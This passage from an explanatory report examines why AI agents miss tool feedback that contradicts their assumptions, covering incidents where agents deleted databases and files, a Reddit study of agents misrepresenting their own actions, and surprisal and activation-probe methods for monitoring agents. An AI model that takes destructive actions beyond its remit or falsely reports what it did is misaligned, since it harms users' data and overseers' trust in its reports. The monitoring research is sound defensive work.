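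Prisma emptied all 22 tables and rebuilt the structure from outdated files. Two tables disappeared because the old files didn't include them. Within minutes, the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, then told the developer it had destroyed the database and was at fault. The developer recovered most of the data from backups and other sources.

The agent chose the wrong target, but it later recognized the damage and reported it truthfully. Antipov does not describe the agent seeing anything that contradicted its assumption before it ran the command, so better attention to feedback might not have prevented the loss, but checking the database address first could have. Permissions also mattered. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask before it takes particular actions, but Fortune (2026) reports that some programmers let it act without asking to save time.

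A single faulty command can also act on the wrong target. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a forum post about Google's Antigravity agent, a user quotes the agent's statement that a syntax error made its delete command apply to the root of the hard drive. If so, the agent had no contradictory feedback to notice until the command had started deleting the wrong files.

Sometimes the feedback itself recommends the harmful action. Prisma writes that older versions of its tool suggested a database reset whenever they encountered a state they couldn't handle. People followed the suggestion and lost their data, and later their agents did the same. Such an agent has read the message and followed it, so to avoid the loss it would have to consider whether the advice suits a live database.

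Too little is known about the largest file loss to classify it. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported in September 2026 that, according to one developer, Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The claim comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. These figures show how much harm the agent could do, but not what it had assumed or whether any result contradicted that assumption.

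### What users report

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger collection of accounts, of less dramatic failures. It draws on 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A GPT-5.1 classifier found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts, where a failure is a case in which an agent handled a task in a way the user didn't expect. The paper sorts these failures into 23 categories, and the table shows the ones closest to missed or misread feedback.

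| Category | What the agent did | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution misrepresentation | Gave a false account of its own actions | 679 | 10.3% |
| Environment misrepresentation | Gave a false account of what exists or its condition | 213 | 3.2% |
| Environment adaptation failure | Kept to a plan after circumstances had changed | 35 | 0.5% |
| Unbounded or idle execution | Kept running without making progress | 1,017 | 15.4% |

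The 35 adaptation failures are the most relevant to whether agents notice change, but the low number doesn't show that such failures are rare, because users see the consequences more easily than the cause. If an agent misses a failed command, its user may complain about a false report or an endless loop, and the post will then count under one of those categories. In one example of execution misrepresentation, an agent reported calling a function that it had only defined. It's unclear from the post whether the agent knew it hadn't called the function.

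The classifier also missed some failures. In a check against human labels on 95 posts, 95% of its labels were correct on average across the categories, but it found only 66% of the labels people had assigned. It may have missed a larger share in the full collection, because 70 of those 95 posts were ones it had already tagged as failures.

### Why reports give no failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of times an agent could have failed. Reddit posts leave out most of the successful runs and an unknown share of the failures. The expected number of posts about a failure is roughly

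posts = runs × failure rate × share noticed × share posted

Suppose agents complete a million runs. One kind of failure affects 1% of them, and users notice a tenth of these failures and write a post for 1% of those they notice. That produces 10 posts. Another kind affects only 0.01% of runs, but users notice every case and write a post for a tenth of them. That also produces 10 posts, although the first kind of failure is 100 times as common.

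Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users and found almost no correlation (0.03) between the ranking of failures on Reddit and the ranking by how many users had experienced each one. Users' recall was also unreliable. When asked for a personal example, only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the relevant kind. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later read a description of it said they had experienced it. Users also rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice, so posts may underrepresent them.

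Changes over time are equally hard to interpret. The share of reported failures in which agents departed from instructions or plans fell from 31.4% to 20.7% over the 18 months. Agents may have improved, but the share would also fall if reports of other failures grew faster. Even the survey doesn't provide a failure rate, because users reported whether they had ever encountered a failure but not how many tasks they had given their agents.

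News stories are even more selective, because an agent that misses a failed mkdir and loses nothing doesn't make the news. An agent needs enough access to cause a large loss, so excess permissions will appear in nearly every story, however common missed feedback is. The number of stories about an accident mostly reflects press interest. The AI Incident Database lists five reports for the Replit deletion and one for the Gemini CLI loss, but each is a single accident.

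A company that keeps its agents' logs can estimate directly how often they miss feedback that contradicts their assumptions. It can draw a random sample of sessions, find those in which an observation contradicted the agent's assumption, and count how often the agent carried on regardless. Even a sample with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *f* exceeds about 3/*n*. With no failures in 1,000 cases, the company could be fairly confident that its agents miss fewer than 0.3% of the contradictions that reviewers can recognize in the logs.

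## Measuring surprise from token probabilities

A score that marks unlikely tool results could show people reviewing an agent's logs where to look, and could prompt the agent to check a result before continuing. A language model can assign a probability to every token that a tool returns, so the score takes little extra computation. But only one published experiment appears to have tested such a score directly on results that contradict an agent's context. In that experiment, the score flagged some kinds of false results but did not flag others.

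### Scoring a tool result

The surprisal of a token *x* is

*s*(*x*) = −log₂ *p*(*x* | all earlier tokens)

and its unit is the bit. A token with probability 1 carries 0 bits, one with probability 0.5 carries 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. As Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, points out, "surprise" in this sense describes a probability and doesn't attribute a feeling to the model.

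Scoring a result takes five steps:

1. Give the model the whole context up to and including the result.
2. Run the model once without generating anything. At each position, it computes probabilities for the next token from the tokens before it.
3. Read the probability of each token that the tool returned, and convert it to bits.
4. Combine the token scores by adding them, averaging them or taking the highest.
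5. Compare the result with scores from normal runs of the same tool, and set a threshold for an alarm.

Suppose the invoice agent has billed $120 and the model gives "1.20" a probability of 0.02. The surprisal is −log₂ 0.02, or 5.6 bits. If the software splits the number into "1" and ".20", with probabilities of 0.025 and 0.8, their surprisals of 5.3 and 0.3 bits also add up to 5.6.

Averaging can hide a wrong number. In a reply of 200 tokens, those 5.6 bits add only 0.03 bits to the average. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the training method of that name, reports that Qwen3-14B's average on terminal output ranged from about 0.35 to 0.56 bits per token across three sets of tasks before training. Normal variation on that scale could easily hide the wrong total. Using the highest token score instead avoids this, but then a single odd token can trigger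 an alarm.

### Correcting for random text

Tool results also contain text that nobody could predict. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) gives IDs, product names and random strings as examples. If the invoice tool adds a random eight-digit hexadecimal request number, each digit has 16 equally likely values and so carries 4 bits. The whole number carries 32 bits, more than five times as many as the wrong total, even though it has nothing to do with the invoice.

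The remedy is to subtract the surprisal that the model's own probabilities imply on average. This expected surprisal is the entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log₂ *p*(*v*)

where the sum runs over every token *v* that could come next. For a random hexadecimal digit, *H* is 4 bits, so nothing remains after the subtraction.

For the total, suppose the model gives 120.00 a probability of 0.95, 1.20 a probability of 0.02, and three other amounts 0.01 each. For the status, suppose it gives "ok" 0.97 and "error" 0.03. Treating each value as a whole, the scores in bits are:

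| Part of the reply | Surprisal | Expected surprisal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status "ok" | 0.04 | 0.19 | −0.15 |
| Total "1.20" | 5.64 | 0.38 | +5.26 |
| Random request number | 32.00 | 32.00 | 0.00 |

Without the correction, the reply with the wrong total scores 37.7 bits and a correct reply scores 32.1. With the correction, they score 5.1 and −0.5 bits, so the wrong total stands out.

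In *Adaptive Pre-training Data Detection for Large Language Models via Surprising Tokens*, Zhang and Wu (2024) use a similar idea to test whether a model saw a text in training. They look for tokens where the model is "certain but wrong", meaning that the entropy is low and the actual token is improbable. A low probability means little where the entropy is high, because every candidate is improbable.

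Ai (2026), in *Mean-Field Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the surprisal:

*z* = (*s* − *H*) ÷ √*V*

where *V* is the variance of the surprisal under the model's probabilities. Ai used this to find important steps in written reasoning. On tool results, it could exaggerate trivial changes in format. The wrong total gets a *z* of 3.9. But if the model gives a comma a probability of 0.9999 and a semicolon 0.0001, and the tool returns the semicolon, *z* is about 100.

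The correction also needs the full list of probabilities, but many interfaces return only the most likely tokens. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a study of agents on reasoning tasks, estimates entropy by rescaling this partial list to sum to one. If the list included only five of the 16 hexadecimal digits, the estimate would be 2.3 bits per digit instead of 4. The request number would then seem to carry 13.4 bits of unexpected information, far more than the wrong total does.

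### Changes that raise no alarm

If the tool returns only "status ok", the model gives that reply the same high probability whether the field takes dollars or cents. The surprisal is 0.04 bits in both cases, so no threshold can separate them.

A false value can also go undetected when the model has no firm expectation. The inflated record counts in Dip and colleagues' study could be an example. If the model assigns about equal probability to thousands of counts, the false count is no more surprising than the true one, and the entropy correction removes its surprisal.

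Surprisal measures how badly a prediction failed, but a failed prediction doesn't always mean the environment has changed. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 measures of surprise from research on the brain and behavior, and separates those that measure a failed prediction from those that measure the probability of a change. To estimate the probability of a change, an observer has to consider how likely the observation would be under a new rule as well as under the old one.

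A tester could try this by scoring the same reply twice, once with the tool definition in dollars and once with it in cents. If "1.20" has a probability of 0.02 under dollars and 0.9 under cents, it is 45 times as likely under cents. If the tester initially put the chance that the field had changed at 1 in 200, Bayes' rule raises it to 18%. The random request number is equally unlikely under both definitions, so it cancels out. This approach is inferred from the mathematics, and there is no published test of it on agents. It works only if somebody has guessed the possible new rule.

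### How many alarms are real

The usual way to set a threshold is to choose a percentile of past scores. For example, *Endogenous and Exogenous Memory for World Action Models* (2026) describes a robot memory that saves an observation only if its surprise exceeds a chosen quantile of earlier scores. A threshold at the 95th percentile of scores for normal results falsely flags 5% of those results.

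That rate is a problem because changes are rare. Suppose one step in 200 brings the first evidence of a change, and the score detects 90% of these. In 10,000 steps:

| Steps | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With evidence of a change | 50 | 45 |
| Normal | 9,950 | about 498 |

Only 45 of the 543 alarms, or about 8%, are real. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.45% for half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate.

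Whether 8% is good enough depends on what an alarm triggers. If it makes the agent reread an invoice, the agent will do about 12 checks for each change it catches, which may be less trouble than sending 40 wrong invoices. If each alarm stops the agent until a person responds, people will soon ignore the alarms.

Requiring two alarms in a row would help if the change lasts and the scores are independent. Detection would fall to 81% and false alarms to 0.25%, so about 62% of the double alarms would be real. But independence is doubtful. Once "total 1.20" is in the context, the model may find it less surprising that an $80 invoice returns "total 0.80". An earlier result can also make the next one more surprising. In the direct test on tool results, this happened in all 51 tasks that had an error message, where the normal result after the error became less predictable.

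A more flexible method is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which adds up evidence over time and resets to zero when the evidence points the other way. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used a learned version to find where a model's own text starts to contain invented content. In the cases it caught, this version took 11 to 13 tokens to detect the invented content, compared with 31 for a simpler detector with the same false-alarm rate. Results on an agent's observations could be quite different.

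Adding up scores can also increase false alarms. In a simulation in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026), a running monitor of entropy-corrected log probabilities raised an alarm on 63% of healthy streams of generated tokens. It caught only 42% of the streams in which the model confidently repeated itself. A tester should therefore measure the false-alarm rate over whole sessions as well as single steps.

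### A direct test on tool results

Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, used 53 retail tasks from τ²-bench, the set of simulated customer-service tasks. They replayed the correct actions for each task up to a call that looks up an order, then inserted either the true result or one of three altered ones:

- an error message in place of the order
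- the order with a false but valid status
- the order with a payment ID in the right format that didn't belong to the customer

The open model Qwen3-8B scored each result in two contexts. One held only the tool's schema, which describes what the tool returns. The other also held the conversation and all earlier tool results. If *S* is the average surprisal per token, then

gap = *S*(full context) − *S*(schema only)

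The full context should make a true result easier to predict, and the gap was negative for all 53 true results. A value that conflicts with the conversation should raise the gap. The table counts the tasks in which each measure was higher than with the true result, or in which the most likely next action changed. The last column leaves out tasks where the agent's next action was already almost certain.

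| Altered result | Schema-only surprisal rose | Gap rose | Next action changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | 53 of 53 | 45 of 53 | 15 of 22 |
| False order status | 25 of 46 | 26 of 46 | 6 of 20 |
| Wrong payment ID | 18 of 37 | 30 of 37 | 0 of 16 |

Error messages were easy to detect, but a harness can usually recognize these signalled failures without token probabilities. The payment ID result is more useful. The gap rose in 30 of the 31 tasks where the correct ID had already appeared in the context, and in none of the six where it hadn't. The false status raised the gap about as often as expected by chance. The model could detect that the status was false only by connecting it with what the customer had described or with the store's policy.

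The score therefore seems to detect conflicts between written values better than conflicts in meaning. If so, "total 1.20" should stand out more when the user asked for a $120 invoice than when the user asked to bill three hours at $40.

These counts are not detection rates, because Xu and colleagues compared each altered result with the true result for the same task, which a monitor in real use wouldn't have. They report no alarm threshold or false-alarm rate, so their figures can't be used in the calculation above. They also tested only one small model, on one kind of task, with one altered call per run.

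### Why the agent may carry on anyway

The wrong payment ID usually raised the gap but did not change the most likely next action in any of the 16 tasks. The false status barely affected surprisal, but from the altered result onward it changed the most likely action at 15 decision points. Nine of the new actions would have modified the store's data, and none would have checked the order again. After an error message, by contrast, 16 of 28 changes were to a tool that rereads data.

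Surprisal can fail to predict behavior because the model computes them at different points. The probability of "1.20" depends on the text before it, while the probabilities of the next action depend on the whole text, which includes "1.20" but not its surprisal. The model may still keep some internal trace of the surprise. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that a surprising input token affects how uncertain the model is about the next one, but this effect may not be large enough to change a tool call.

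An unchanged action can also be reasonable. For example, a wrong payment ID matters when the agent issues a refund, but it may not affect the next lookup.

The harness has to act on an alarm for it to influence the agent reliably, for example by prompting the agent to check the result. A similar reminder made gpt-oss-120b more likely to use the solution files in Engländer and colleagues' tests. No one has tested whether a reminder triggered by surprisal would help as much. With 11 false alarms for every real one, an agent might waste many steps or learn from the context to ignore the reminders.

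An agent's uncertainty about its own actions is a poor substitute for its surprise at feedback. An agent can be certain of its next tool call just after a result that should have made it stop. In *AlphaDiana*, the entropy of the tokens that agents generated often fell after tool feedback, whether their final answer was right or wrong. *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, found that the agent's own token probabilities were worse at distinguishing false claims of completion from true ones than several signals drawn only from the agent's behavior.

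### Drift, anomalies and memory

*Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes the closest real case to the invoice example. In a deployed system, a data source silently switched from percentages to decimals, so that 75 became 0.75. A monitoring agent that reviewed logged results in batches caught the change from the shift in values, without using surprisal. For invoices, a program could divide each returned total by the amount the agent sent. A drop in that ratio from 1 to 0.01 is a much clearer sign than 5.6 bits of surprisal, but someone has to decide in advance to check that ratio.

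Surprisal is more useful when nobody knows in advance which value will be wrong. In *Beyond Heavy Log Curation*, Otsu, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) used it to look for cyberattacks in system logs. They trained a model on normal logs, scored how surprising each new entry was given the recent entries, smoothed the scores over time and flagged the high ones. The method was competitive with strong existing detectors. Smoothing suits attacks that leave clusters of odd entries, but it would weaken the signal from a single wrong total.

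*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the same mathematics to detect when a provider has changed a model, by monitoring the probabilities of the model's output. For example, it reports a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure between June and December 2025. Such a change could explain why an agent suddenly behaves differently, but this method wouldn't reveal a change in the agent's tools.

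Some memory systems use surprise to decide what to keep. *Worth Remembering* (2026) uses surprise this way in a robot's visual memory. It also describes an earlier system, EM-LLM, that splits a long text into events at points where token surprisal is high. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) calculates surprisal over a stored list of possible values for one fact, instead of over tokens. An invoice agent with such a memory could store "dollars" and "cents" as possible units and ignore random request numbers. None of these designs shows how often an agent would notice a changed tool.

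### Getting the probabilities

Scoring an observation requires probabilities for input tokens, and the main commercial interfaces focus on output.

| Provider or software | Documented access |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Log probabilities for the model's messages |
| Google | Log probabilities for output tokens, on some models |
| Anthropic | Always empty in its OpenAI-compatible interface |
| vLLM, for open models | Log probabilities for both input and output tokens |

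OpenAI describes its log-probability option as covering "assistant messages", and in the bug report *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user notes that it excludes reasoning. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* likewise describes probabilities for the chosen output tokens. Even output-token probabilities have become harder to get. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user quotes an error message that the feature isn't supported for preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* reports the same problem with Gemini 3.6 Flash, but not with the older 2.5 Flash. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese version of its compatibility guide, lists the log-probability field as always empty.

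People who host an open model themselves have better access. The forum answer *What is the purpose of prompt logprobs?* explains that vLLM, a program for running open models, can return the log probability of each input token through its prompt_logprobs setting.

Someone whose agent runs on a closed model can give a copy of its context to an open model for scoring. Ai similarly used Qwen3-8B to score reasoning by the larger Qwen3-Max. The scores reflect what the open model would have predicted, so they can flag odd results but don't establish what the agent expected. Providers of closed models may also hide the models' reasoning, so the copied context may be incomplete.

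The model that performs best as an agent may not be the best one for measuring surprise. Standard fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate an agent's actions but not to predict what the tools return. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, found that this made Qwen3 models worse at predicting terminal output than they were before the training. Training on the outputs as well preserved this ability.

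On tasks like those in its training, ECHO cut Qwen3-14B's average surprisal on terminal output from about 0.35 to 0.10 bits per token, while ordinary reinforcement learning barely changed it. Lower surprisal on normal output should make a contradiction easier to see, but Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test the model as a change detector. Its predictions could become outdated if a tool's output format changes permanently, and every result in the new format would raise an alarm until somebody retrained the model or gave it the new documentation.

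## Reading signs of error from a model's internal states

Surprisal measures only how well a model predicted a piece of text. To make each prediction, the model computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, which may hold information that never appears in the agent's messages. If the invoice agent's activations differed whenever a total was wrong, a harness could detect the difference and prompt a check, even when the agent didn't mention the error.

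A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. Researchers studying agents have mostly trained probes to detect mistakes in an agent's own actions, and one study has found a trace of surprise in a model's internal states. No published study appears to have tested whether activations reveal that an agent's assumption about a tool is no longer true.

### Three targets that are easy to confuse

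| What the probe would detect | Example |
|---|---|
| "My action was wrong" | The agent enters the client's ID as the amount |
| "This text is unexpected" | The tool returns its usual reply in French |
| "My assumption no longer holds" | The tool returns "total 1.20" because the field now takes cents |

Each of these can occur without the others. The wrong ID is a mistake even before the tool replies. A reply in French is unexpected, but the amount field may still take dollars. If the tool switches to cents without notice, a call with the amount 120 still matches the old documentation, so a probe that learned to detect violations of the documentation will probably not flag it.

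### How to train a probe

To train a linear probe that detects wrong tool calls, a researcher can follow five steps:

1. Collect activations. Run the model on many tasks and save its activations at a chosen point, such as the last token of each tool call. Every layer of the model produces a list of numbers for each token, often thousands of numbers long.
2. Label the calls. Mark each one right or wrong by comparing it with a known correct call.
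3. Fit the classifier. If **h** is the list of activations, find weights **w** and a constant *b* that make *p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*) high for wrong calls and low for right ones. The function σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so a weighted sum of 2 gives *p* = 0.88.
4. Test it on unseen tasks. If attempts at the same task appear in both training and testing, the probe can score well by recognizing the task.
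5. Repeat the training with shuffled labels, and confirm that performance falls to chance. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that linear probes can be accurate even on random control tasks, partly because activations offer so many numbers to fit.

The usual score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen wrong call above a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

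Outsiders can do this only with open models, since providers of closed ones don't share activations.

### Errors in the agent's own calls

In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) collected tool calls from 18 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each model attempted 750 single-step tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with known correct calls. With the least accurate models excluded, probes on most of the remaining models scored above 0.80 at most layers and did best in the middle to late layers.

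The baseline was perplexity, which measures how improbable a call was under the model's own output probabilities. Its score averaged 0.62 for models with about 8 billion parameters and 0.80 for those with 70 billion. The probes' average score rose by only about 0.06 between the two groups, so their lead over perplexity shrank by about 0.12. A tester who can see only output probabilities is therefore at less of a disadvantage with a large model.

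The probes also detected kinds of error they weren't trained on. Many of those trained on wrong values, missing parameters and syntax errors scored above 0.75 on unnecessary calls, invented names and wrong data types. Changing the dataset lowered scores more. When Yeats and colleagues trained and tested probes for wrong values on a second dataset, the probes scored at least 0.92, but they scored at best 0.70 to 0.75 when trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

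As with surprisal, false alarms are a problem. At a threshold that caught 90% of wrong calls, probes on the largest models also flagged about 34% of the right ones. If a tenth of all calls are wrong, only 23% of the alarms are real.

A second study found that activations can predict a mistake before the agent starts writing. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, ran Qwen2.5-7B on live websites and gave it a list of the actions available on each page. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, the agent chose something that wasn't on the list, often a search box that the page didn't have. A probe on the activations at the last prompt token predicted these invalid actions with an AUROC of 0.80. This comes closer to detecting missed evidence, because the list contradicted the agent's idea of the page. But the probe's labels recorded only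 whether the action was valid, and an agent can choose an invalid action for reasons other than overlooking the list.

In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes on ordinary runs of three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They then tested the probes on further ordinary runs and on runs whose context included text meant to mislead the agent. They compared each probe with the entropy and log probability of the tool call's tokens, and with the agreement between repeated samples. The probe was not significantly better in any of the 72 comparisons and was significantly worse in six, all involving Qwen2.5-14B under one adversarial condition. In those six, the probe scored 0.43, which is worse than guessing, while entropy scored 0.76.

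Entropy also beat the probe on ordinary runs of all three models, scoring 0.80 to the probe's 0.62 for Qwen2.5-7B, so the adversarial text can't be the whole explanation. Bhandari and Lingthep read the last layer just before the call, whereas Yeats and colleagues read several layers, once the model had written the call. The later reading contains more information, which may be why the two studies disagree about whether probes beat simple measures of uncertainty.

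### Hard tasks and failing runs

A probe can also seem to detect failure when it has only recognized a hard task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks from the Django project. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor could seem to detect failure in these attempts by giving each one its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, without using any information from the run itself.

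There are ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 pairs:

- In 81 pairs, a failure on the hard task meets a success on the easy one, and the predictor ranks them correctly.
- In 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task and tie, which counts as half right.
- In one pair, a failure on the easy task meets a success on the hard one, and the predictor ranks them wrongly.

Although the AUROC is (81 + 9) ÷ 100 = 0.90, the predictor does no better than chance within either task. It could help decide which tasks to give the agent, but not when to interrupt a run.

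Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model. They trained probes on activations from two open coding models after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns. Within tasks, the probes' scores averaged 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. The second model's data were precise enough to rule out a score of about 0.55 or higher, but not a weaker signal.

They also built a baseline from three numbers that reflect the run's length: the position of the current token, its logarithm and the number of turns so far. When all tasks were pooled, this baseline beat the best probe, which had 2,048 inputs, by 0.03 to 0.09 at every checkpoint. Within tasks the baseline scored about 0.50, and neither it nor the probe was much use for telling which run would fail.

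Predictions of failure based on the agent's visible behavior improved as the run went on. In one collection of older models, the within-task score rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. In another collection, failures were harder to predict for more capable models. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under two token budgets, stopping runs early helped only once the within-task score reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

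In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) trained probes on activations from runs they had collected for a different purpose. The probes predicted whether the program the agent was editing currently passed its tests, with scores of up to 0.83. They also predicted the results of edits up to about 25 steps ahead. The researchers never used runs of the same task for both training and testing, and when they shuffled the labels, the scores fell to 0.50. These precautions stop a probe from memorizing particular tasks, but it could still learn general signs of difficulty. That may account for part of the 0.83 and for the scores that stayed slightly above chance 50 steps ahead.

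Task failure is a poor sign that a model missed a contradiction. Its internal states could therefore predict failure only weakly in the first ten turns and still show a clear signal just after a result that contradicts its expectations.

### Whether the model uses the signal

Activations hold traces of much of what is in the context, and later layers may ignore many of them. A probe can therefore find information that has no effect on what the model does. Steering tests for an effect by changing the activations while the model runs:

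**h**′ = **h** + *α***d**

Here **d** is the direction found by the probe or another method, and *α* sets how far the activations are pushed along it. If behavior changes, and a push of the same size in a random direction has little effect, then **d** can influence the model. But a large push may have effects that ordinary activations never have. A stricter test copies the natural value along **d** from one prompt into a matching one.

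Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, gave models a false claim, stated either confidently, as in "The grass is definitely purple", or as an unverified rumor, and then asked for the color. Qwen2.5-7B followed the confident version 90% of the time and the rumor 14% of the time. They found a direction in the model's internal states that separated confident claims from rumors. Shifting the states toward the confident side raised the rate at which the model followed rumors from 14% to 76%, and shifting them the other way cut the rate for confident claims from 90% to 6%.

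Copying natural values between matching prompts at eight layers had a smaller effect. It closed 68% of the gap in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama 3.1 8B and 30% in OLMo 2 7B. These figures add the movement in both directions, so the total would be 200% if the two groups traded places. In Qwen, each group moved on average about a third of the way toward the other.

In questions about countries and US states, the same kind of signal could be read from the model's internal states but had little effect on its choices. A direction learned on one topic separated confident claims from rumors on the other almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. Intervening along that direction changed the model's choices by at most 0.04, while the wording itself changed them by more than 0.45. Shih and colleagues changed only one layer at a time in this test, so changing several at once might have had more effect.

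Steering can also correct an agent. In the web-agent study, it fixed 85% of the invented actions but spoiled 7% of the valid ones. At those rates, it helps when a third of actions are invented, but it spoils more actions than it fixes when the share is below about 7.6%. Much of the benefit disappeared when Aghzal and colleagues changed the action list from JSON, a data format, to a numbered list. The steering direction evidently reflected the format as well as the error, so a harness update could break such a safeguard without warning.

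### An internal trace of surprise

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, published in May 2026, Asvin G. and Lindsey studied how models react to text they did not write. The entropy of a model's next-token probabilities, a measure of its uncertainty, was three to four times lower on text the model wrote itself. In a controlled comparison, five models read one another's answers to the same 20 questions, and each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) for models of about 70 billion parameters, and close to zero at 2 billion.

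Researchers sorted activations from Llama 3.1 70B by the surprisal of the token the model had just read, then averaged them in groups. The averages formed an orderly curve from low to high surprise. Steering the model toward the high end raised the entropy of its next prediction, and steering it toward the low end reduced the entropy, so this internal representation of surprise affects the model's output.

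They found a similar curve for the model's own entropy, which was just as easy to read. Steering along its full range of 0.93 nats changed the output entropy by only about 0.04 nats in chat. A probe alone could not have distinguished this trace, which barely affects the output, from the one that does affect it.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also fixed the context, added one token at a time and measured the entropy before it (*H*) and after it (*H*′). With *S* as the token's surprisal, the results roughly fit a line:

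(*H*′ − *H*) ÷ *H* ≈ *a*(*S* − *H*) ÷ *H* + *β*

*S* − *H* is the same entropy-corrected surprisal that distinguishes a wrong total from a random request number. If the line held for tool results, the request number would have no special effect, but the total of 1.20 should make the model much less certain about the next token.

But the tool also supplies the next token after "1.20", so the added uncertainty can affect the agent only if it lasts until the agent writes its own message. There is some evidence that it can. When the experimenters began a model's answer with a topic the model would probably not have chosen, its entropy stayed higher through the next few hundred tokens. Even if the uncertainty lasts, the agent might vary its wording without checking the invoice.

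Another experiment suggests that reporting a mismatch relies on a separate mechanism. The experimenters asked Llama whether someone else had written the start of its answer, and they could reverse its judgment by altering what the model had stored about the user's question. The part of the change that lay along the surprise and entropy curves had no effect, and the rest produced the full reversal. An agent might likewise have an internal trace of surprise about "total 1.20" without mentioning it, or mention the total without relying on that trace.

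Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test tool outputs or long agent runs, in which the model's own text alternates with text from other sources. Most of the work on internal surprise used a single model from 2024.

### Conflicts with memory and within the context

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes three kinds of conflict: between the context and what the model learned in training, between parts of the context, and between things the model learned. The invoice agent can face the first two. A total of 1.20 may contradict its learned belief that "amount" means dollars, the tool definition in its context, or both.

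The direction that Shih and colleagues found tracks how confidently a prompt presents a claim. They derived it from prompts in which the claim was true. It could help explain why an agent believes its documentation over a result, but it does not detect such a conflict, so a harness could not use it to flag one.

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, studied contradictory examples within the context. Four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had to work out a rule, such as which arithmetic operation a symbol stood for, from up to eight examples. One false example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average. When the false example turned a right answer from Qwen3-4B into a wrong one, the model had adopted that example's operation in 81% of cases.

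Using probes, Jiao and colleagues found both the true and the false rule in the models' early and middle layers, but the models selected one only in the late layers. Performance improved by more than 10% when the researchers disabled a few attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. The models had evidently represented the right rule but selected the wrong one.

When a tool changes, the agent needs to do the opposite and give more weight to the result that differs from the earlier ones. If five invoices come back in dollars and the sixth in a different unit, only the sixth reflects the new rule. An intervention that made the model trust the majority would make it worse at noticing the change. The probes detected which rules were present in the activations, but the model may represent two rules without recognizing that they conflict.

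Researchers have tried to detect contradictions from a model's activations. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) trained linear and nonlinear probes to sort activations into four classes of conflict, in models that reason about images as well as text. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), neither a linear probe nor a small neural network could reliably detect contradictions from late layers. The information might have been lost by then, or other activations might have obscured it. Neither study addresses a tool that stops behaving as it used to.

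### Testing for a broken assumption

A probe for the third target needs examples in which the same observation contradicts the agent's assumption in one run and fits it in another. For example, in one run the user asks for a $120 invoice, the tool definition specifies dollars, the agent sends 120, and the tool returns "total 1.20". In the matching run, the user asks for a $1.20 invoice and the definition specifies cents, so the same call and reply are correct.

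The tester should add harmless surprises, such as a new field or a reply in French, and label them as non-contradictions. Otherwise the probe may learn to detect unexpected text rather than contradictions. Training the probe on some tools and testing it on others would show whether it had learned more than the typical values of one field. The probe should also outperform surprisal, which takes less compute and needs no labels.

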